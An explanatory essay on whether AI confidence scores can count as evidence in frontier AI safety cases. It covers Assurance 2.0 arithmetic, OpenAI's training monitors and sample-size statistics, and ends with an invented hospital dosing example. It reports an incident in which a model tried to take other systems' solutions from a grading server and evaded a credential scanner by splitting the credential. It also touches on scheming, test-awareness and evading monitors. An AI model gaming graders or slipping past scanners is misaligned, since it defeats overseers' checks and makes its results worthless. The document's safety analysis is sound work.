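A model's confidence in its answers can differ greatly from an assessor's confidence in a safety claim, even when both are justified. Suppose a model reports 99.5% confidence in every answer and is perfectly calibrated, so that 5 in every 1,000 answers are wrong. An assessor who knows this should have no confidence in the claim that at most 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong.

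*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the assessor's kind of confidence with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If 19 out of 20 such forecasts have come true, a listener can be 95% confident in the next one. Frontier AI safety cases have no comparable record, so the assessor has to work out a confidence level from the parts of the argument.

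### From seven judgements to one number

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. The team builds an argument in which each step follows from the one below. It then searches for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a step, and decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

The worked example is a small, hypothetical part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with invented probabilities. Its main claim is that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this, each with some evidence and a side-claim about why that evidence counts, such as that a drill resembled a real emergency.

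| Sub-claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The company takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh number is the probability that the three steps follow each other without delay. If all seven parts have to hold and they are independent, the assessor multiplies them, which gives about 0.2. She can also add up the doubts:

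$$P(\text{claim}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{7}(1-p_i)$$

This lower bound holds even if the doubts are related. The six doubts in the table already add up to 1.3, so the bound is below zero and the method gives a confidence of 0. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven parts needs a probability of about 99.3%, and a full safety case has many more parts.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument. Practitioners are more sceptical. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 people had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

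Each of the seven places requires the probability that a claim about the system is true. A confidence score from the model can't fill any of them because it is about a single output. Treating a high average score as proof that the system is accurate would also assume that the scores are calibrated in the conditions of use, which the safety case is supposed to show. Barrett and colleagues call this mistake circularity in their checklist for reviewers.

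A claim in a safety case can legitimately include a confidence score, as in "at most 1 in 1,000 answers scored above 0.95 is wrong". The score only determines which answers the claim covers, and labelled tests provide the evidence. This follows Bloomfield and Rushby's suggestion that a case meant to establish a probability should argue for it explicitly.

Barrett and colleagues let a language model be the assessor in one experiment. They assigned 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini different expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and asked each for the probability of an event. The copies then saw a summary of the replies and answered again, for up to five rounds or until they roughly agreed. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters.

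The researchers then asked the panel to estimate the probability of eight possible defeaters in the cyber safety case. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It put the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. When the researchers repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

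That makes the panel reproducible, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Good forecasts of public events are also weak evidence that the model can judge whether a company would follow its emergency plan, and even weaker evidence that it can judge whether models scheme. Barrett and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest adding human experts.

### What developers do now

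OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main safeguards. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, test the barriers that isolate a model from outside systems, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. A live monitor should catch as many harmful actions as possible. Developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set limits that block a run.

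*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes management controls for a training run. Several senior people review the safety documentation, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

None of these safeguards relies on a model's confidence in its own answers, though OpenAI's monitoring does use scores of a different kind. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If a likely serious violation reaches staff, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run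 the models it covers.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research, an outside AI testing organisation, will examine at OpenAI: training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A model's statement that it is 99% sure would be weak evidence for any of these claims.

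Token probabilities do have a place in a more recent OpenAI proposal, but as a measure of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. It would set those limits partly by perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right),$$

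where p_t is the probability the model gave to token t. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and lower values mean better predictions. This measures how well a model predicts text that already exists, so it doesn't establish whether the model's own answers are right. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that they are hard to compare between laboratories.

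The closest published use of a model's own judgement is still the "deference" argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), which would let AI advisors vouch for other systems once the advisors had shown excellent calibration. No developer mentioned above claims to have met that condition. Most of these examples come from OpenAI, so other companies' internal safety cases may differ. However, the nine public model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed also contained no calibration measurements.

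### Safety engineering, standard reporting or no credit

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. Aircraft engineers reduce an engine's risk through decisions made throughout development. Tests such as bird strikes are one part of the safety argument, and an absence of crashes in tests isn't enough on its own. Feakins and colleagues think frontier safety cases are too often made only after the model is finished, on the grounds that testers found nothing wrong with it.

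They also insist that hazard analysis comes first. Engineers identify what could cause harm, assess the risk, reduce it and decide how much is acceptable. A safety case written without that work can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. If developers adopt the name but none of the methods, the success of safety cases in other industries gives no reason to trust AI safety cases.

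One of their complaints is that the template Barrett and colleagues built on offers evidence but no argument for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The seven-day example is part of the case for that same claim and fills in some of the missing steps, although Barrett and colleagues don't present it as a strong argument.

Under this approach, a team relying on confidence scores would start by working out what happens when a wrong answer gets through, who might notice and how much time they would have. It would also measure calibration during development, since post-training can damage it, and treat the choice of training reward as a safety decision.

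OpenAI's guidelines meet part of the criticism because they require an argument before training continues. But they cover only reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. Feakins and colleagues warn against dividing a system's life into separate safety cases, because early decisions affect later risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) comes closer to their position, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

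Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the more modest proposal that developers report calibration alongside accuracy as a standard result. Customers could then see whether an update had made a model more overconfident. Poor calibration would be a good reason to reject an argument that relied on the model's confidence scores, but good calibration would support a claim only about the benchmark.

One reason to give self-reports no credit is that they come from the model under assessment. Its stated confidence can reflect how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct, and can change when someone rewords the question. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If the safety case is about whether the model works against its developer, the model's assurance can't count for much. During training, OpenAI similarly relies mainly on isolation and monitoring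 because it can't yet fully rely on the model to behave well.

Training can also make a useful signal worthless. OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade people monitoring it. A confidence score could lose its value in a similar way if a developer rewards a model whenever its answer is released without review, because the model then has an incentive to report high confidence. The Brier reward avoids this problem only on questions where the training process can check the answer.

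These objections rule out taking a score at face value, but a safety case can still use a filter based on the score if someone has measured how many errors the filter lets through. An assessor can then credit the measured error rate without trusting the model, even if the score isn't a true probability. The three ways of using a score differ in whether anyone can measure that error rate.

### Accepting answers at run time

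For run-time acceptance, the developer would claim that, under stated conditions, at most 1 in 1,000 accepted answers is wrong in a way that matters. The developer also has to state how often the system defers cases to a person, because a system that defers every case meets any error limit.

The test needs real requests, a fixed threshold and people who judge the answers without seeing the scores. By the arithmetic from the lidar tests, showing this limit at 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 independent accepted answers in each condition, with no errors. With one error, the minimum rises to about 4,740. Deferred requests don't count, so a system that accepts half of its requests needs about 6,000 requests in each condition, even if it makes no errors.

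A system whose error rate is below the limit can easily fail this test. If its real error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 2,995 answers without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A developer who wants to pass needs a system well below the limit or a much larger sample.

The accuracy claim is also only one part of the safety case. If the case has seven parts and can tolerate 5% doubt in total, testing accuracy at 95% confidence uses up all of that doubt. Limiting the accuracy claim to one-seventh of it raises the minimum from 2,995 answers to 4,940, which is manageable for a busy service. (Statistical confidence isn't strictly a degree of belief, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.) The other six parts may be harder to support, because sampling answers can't show, for example, that managers will act on an alarm.

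Several things would defeat the claim. The developer might change the model, the prompt or the threshold after the test. Lee and colleagues note that companies often build products on a model from another provider, which can update it without notice. Errors might also come in clusters, so that 2,995 answers contain far fewer independent observations. In some jobs nobody can say which answer is right, so the developer can only compare the system with an existing one. Lee and colleagues point out that this is a weaker basis for the claim, since the existing system may never have been certified as safe.

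Misuse is a more basic problem because the calculation assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, while an attacker looks for requests that don't and can keep trying. A frontier safety case could therefore credit run-time acceptance as protection against ordinary mistakes in a well-defined job, but not against deliberate misuse.

### Signing off finished work

For sign-off, the claim would be that no more than a stated share of the jobs released on an agent's own confidence estimate fail. Testing this means collecting finished jobs of the same kind and checking each one by a method the agent couldn't influence.

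A team that completes 20 comparable jobs a week would need almost three years to collect 2,995, and would probably be using a different model by then. A limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 jobs, or about 15 weeks, which is feasible for small patches but not for rare decisions.

An agent's report might still add to other evidence. Barrett and colleagues describe a way to measure how much. Let C be the claim that the work is correct, E₁ a passed test suite and E₂ the agent's report that it has finished the job. The report multiplies the probability of C by

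$$\frac{P(C\mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C\mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2\mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1)}.$$

When there is no test suite, figures from Zeng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an agent's report of completion should raise confidence that it succeeded. Agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and in about 59% of all steps. The ratio is 1.23, so such a report raises the chance of success from 35% to 43%.

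If the agent can run the test suite itself, its report may add nothing. An agent that has just seen every test pass will usually report success whether or not the tests missed something, so both probabilities on the right are close to 1, and so is their ratio.

Agents can also pass tests in ways nobody wants. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that graded its work. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential in two and reassembled it as the program ran. If this had worked, the model could have been rightly confident of passing, but the result would still have been worthless.

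OpenAI did not see these failures in its pre-deployment tests, and it states that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor.

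On present evidence, a safety case shouldn't credit an agent's claim that its work is finished and correct, though it can treat an admission of failure as a reason to stop. Similarly, if a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, there is good reason to intervene, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it won't cheat.

### Estimating failures and harm

A safety case that used confidence scores to estimate accuracy would claim that the average reported confidence stays close to the real accuracy in the conditions of use. Testing that claim requires labelled outputs from those conditions, and anyone who has them can count the errors directly. The scores would be useful only between rounds of labelling, or in conditions where no outputs have been labelled yet, where the claim is least secure.

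Current results are also far less precise than needed. The better of the two CALIBER models had an ECE of 0.022 on mathematics problems like the ones it was trained on. With an error of that size, a model whose confidence averages 99.9% could be wrong on 2.3% of its answers, 23 times a limit of 1 in 1,000.

A single condition in which accuracy falls but confidence doesn't would disprove the claim that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. For catastrophic harm, nobody has the outcome data to test that claim. A high harm estimate from the model can still be a reason to block an action, as in the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, but a low estimate can't serve as evidence that the action is safe.

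A safety case therefore shouldn't credit reported confidence as a measure of how often a system fails or causes harm. An operator can use it as an alarm, since a sharp drop in average confidence probably means that something has changed and that she should label a new sample. She should also label new samples from time to time when average confidence stays the same.

### One argument in two forms

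Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer staff questions about drug doses and pass uncertain cases to a pharmacist. (The hospital and all its figures are invented.) A weak argument might read:

> The assistant is safe to use for questions about drug doses, because it passes any answer with confidence below 0.95 to a pharmacist. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on medical exam questions is 0.02, and the answers it releases have an average confidence of 0.999.

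Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defeater, and this argument is open to all of them. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a record of wrong doses that the assistant released. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the exam questions were in the training data or that the answer key contains mistakes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence. Here it doesn't follow even if the figures are right, because a small average error on exam questions doesn't limit the share of wrong doses released on a ward.

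The argument also leaves out how often the assistant defers, whether a pharmacist is available, and what happens when a confident answer is wrong. A more defensible version would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On general adult wards, at most 1 in 1,000 doses that the assistant releases is wrong by enough to matter. |
| Scope | One model version, prompt and threshold, and questions in English about 400 listed drugs. Intensive care is excluded. |
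| Evidence | The assistant answered 5,000 real questions in the background, at most one per patient, while pharmacists handled them as usual. It would have released 4,000 answers. Two pharmacists who couldn't see the scores found no wrong dose among them. |
| Deferral | The assistant defers 20% of questions, about 100 of the 500 that arrive each day. The pharmacists can handle 150. |
| Fallback | Ordinary software blocks any dose above the hospital's maximum for that drug and patient, whatever the score. If no pharmacist responds to a deferred question within 30 minutes, it goes to the doctor on call, and the assistant's answer stays unreleased. |
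| Checks in use | Pharmacists recheck 20 randomly chosen released answers a day. |
| Withdrawal | The hospital sends all questions to pharmacists if a recheck finds a wrong dose, if the deferral rate leaves the range of 15% to 25%, or if anyone changes the model, prompt or threshold. |

With no errors in 4,000 independent answers, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.75 per 1,000, so the claim holds by a small margin. Because the test used real questions, the wording gave the model few clues that it was being tested.

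Intensive care is excluded because the assistant was less confident there. Of another 5,000 questions from intensive care, it would have released answers to only 2,000. Those answers also contained no errors, but the upper limit on their error rate is 1.5 per 1,000, which is too high. If the assistant kept deferring at the same rate, the hospital would need about 7,500 questions to make the same claim. Until it has them, a pharmacist answers every intensive care question.

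The evidence is weakest on whether the assistant's errors are independent. If the assistant has learned the wrong dose for a drug, its answers could be wrong for every patient who receives that drug. The 4,000 answers average ten per drug, and some rare drugs may not appear at all. The software check covers all 400 drugs, which is why it mustn't depend on the score. But it catches only overdoses, so the hospital would need another check if underdoses could also cause serious harm.

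A system that meets the limit may still not be safe enough. With 400 answers released a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means a wrong dose every two and a half days on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are, how many the software blocks and how many mistakes pharmacists make now. The hazard analysis that Feakins and colleagues call for has to establish all three before anyone chooses the limit.

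The daily rechecks are slow to reveal a change. If the error rate rose to 1 in 100, the pharmacists would need about 299 rechecks, or 15 days, for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong dose. By then the assistant would have released 6,000 answers, about 60 of them wrong. Doubling the rechecks would halve the delay but raise the pharmacists' workload to 140 questions a day, close to their limit of 150.

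The deferral rate might reveal a problem sooner. A sudden fall from 20% to 5% could mean that an update had made the model more confident, though a steady rate wouldn't prove that nothing had changed.

Sending every question to the pharmacists would also give them 500 a day, when they can handle only 150. The fallback works only if the hospital can call in enough extra staff, which the hospital should test with an unannounced drill. Barrett and colleagues include the same doubt in their seven-day example, where the developer has successfully rehearsed its emergency plan but might not follow it under pressure.
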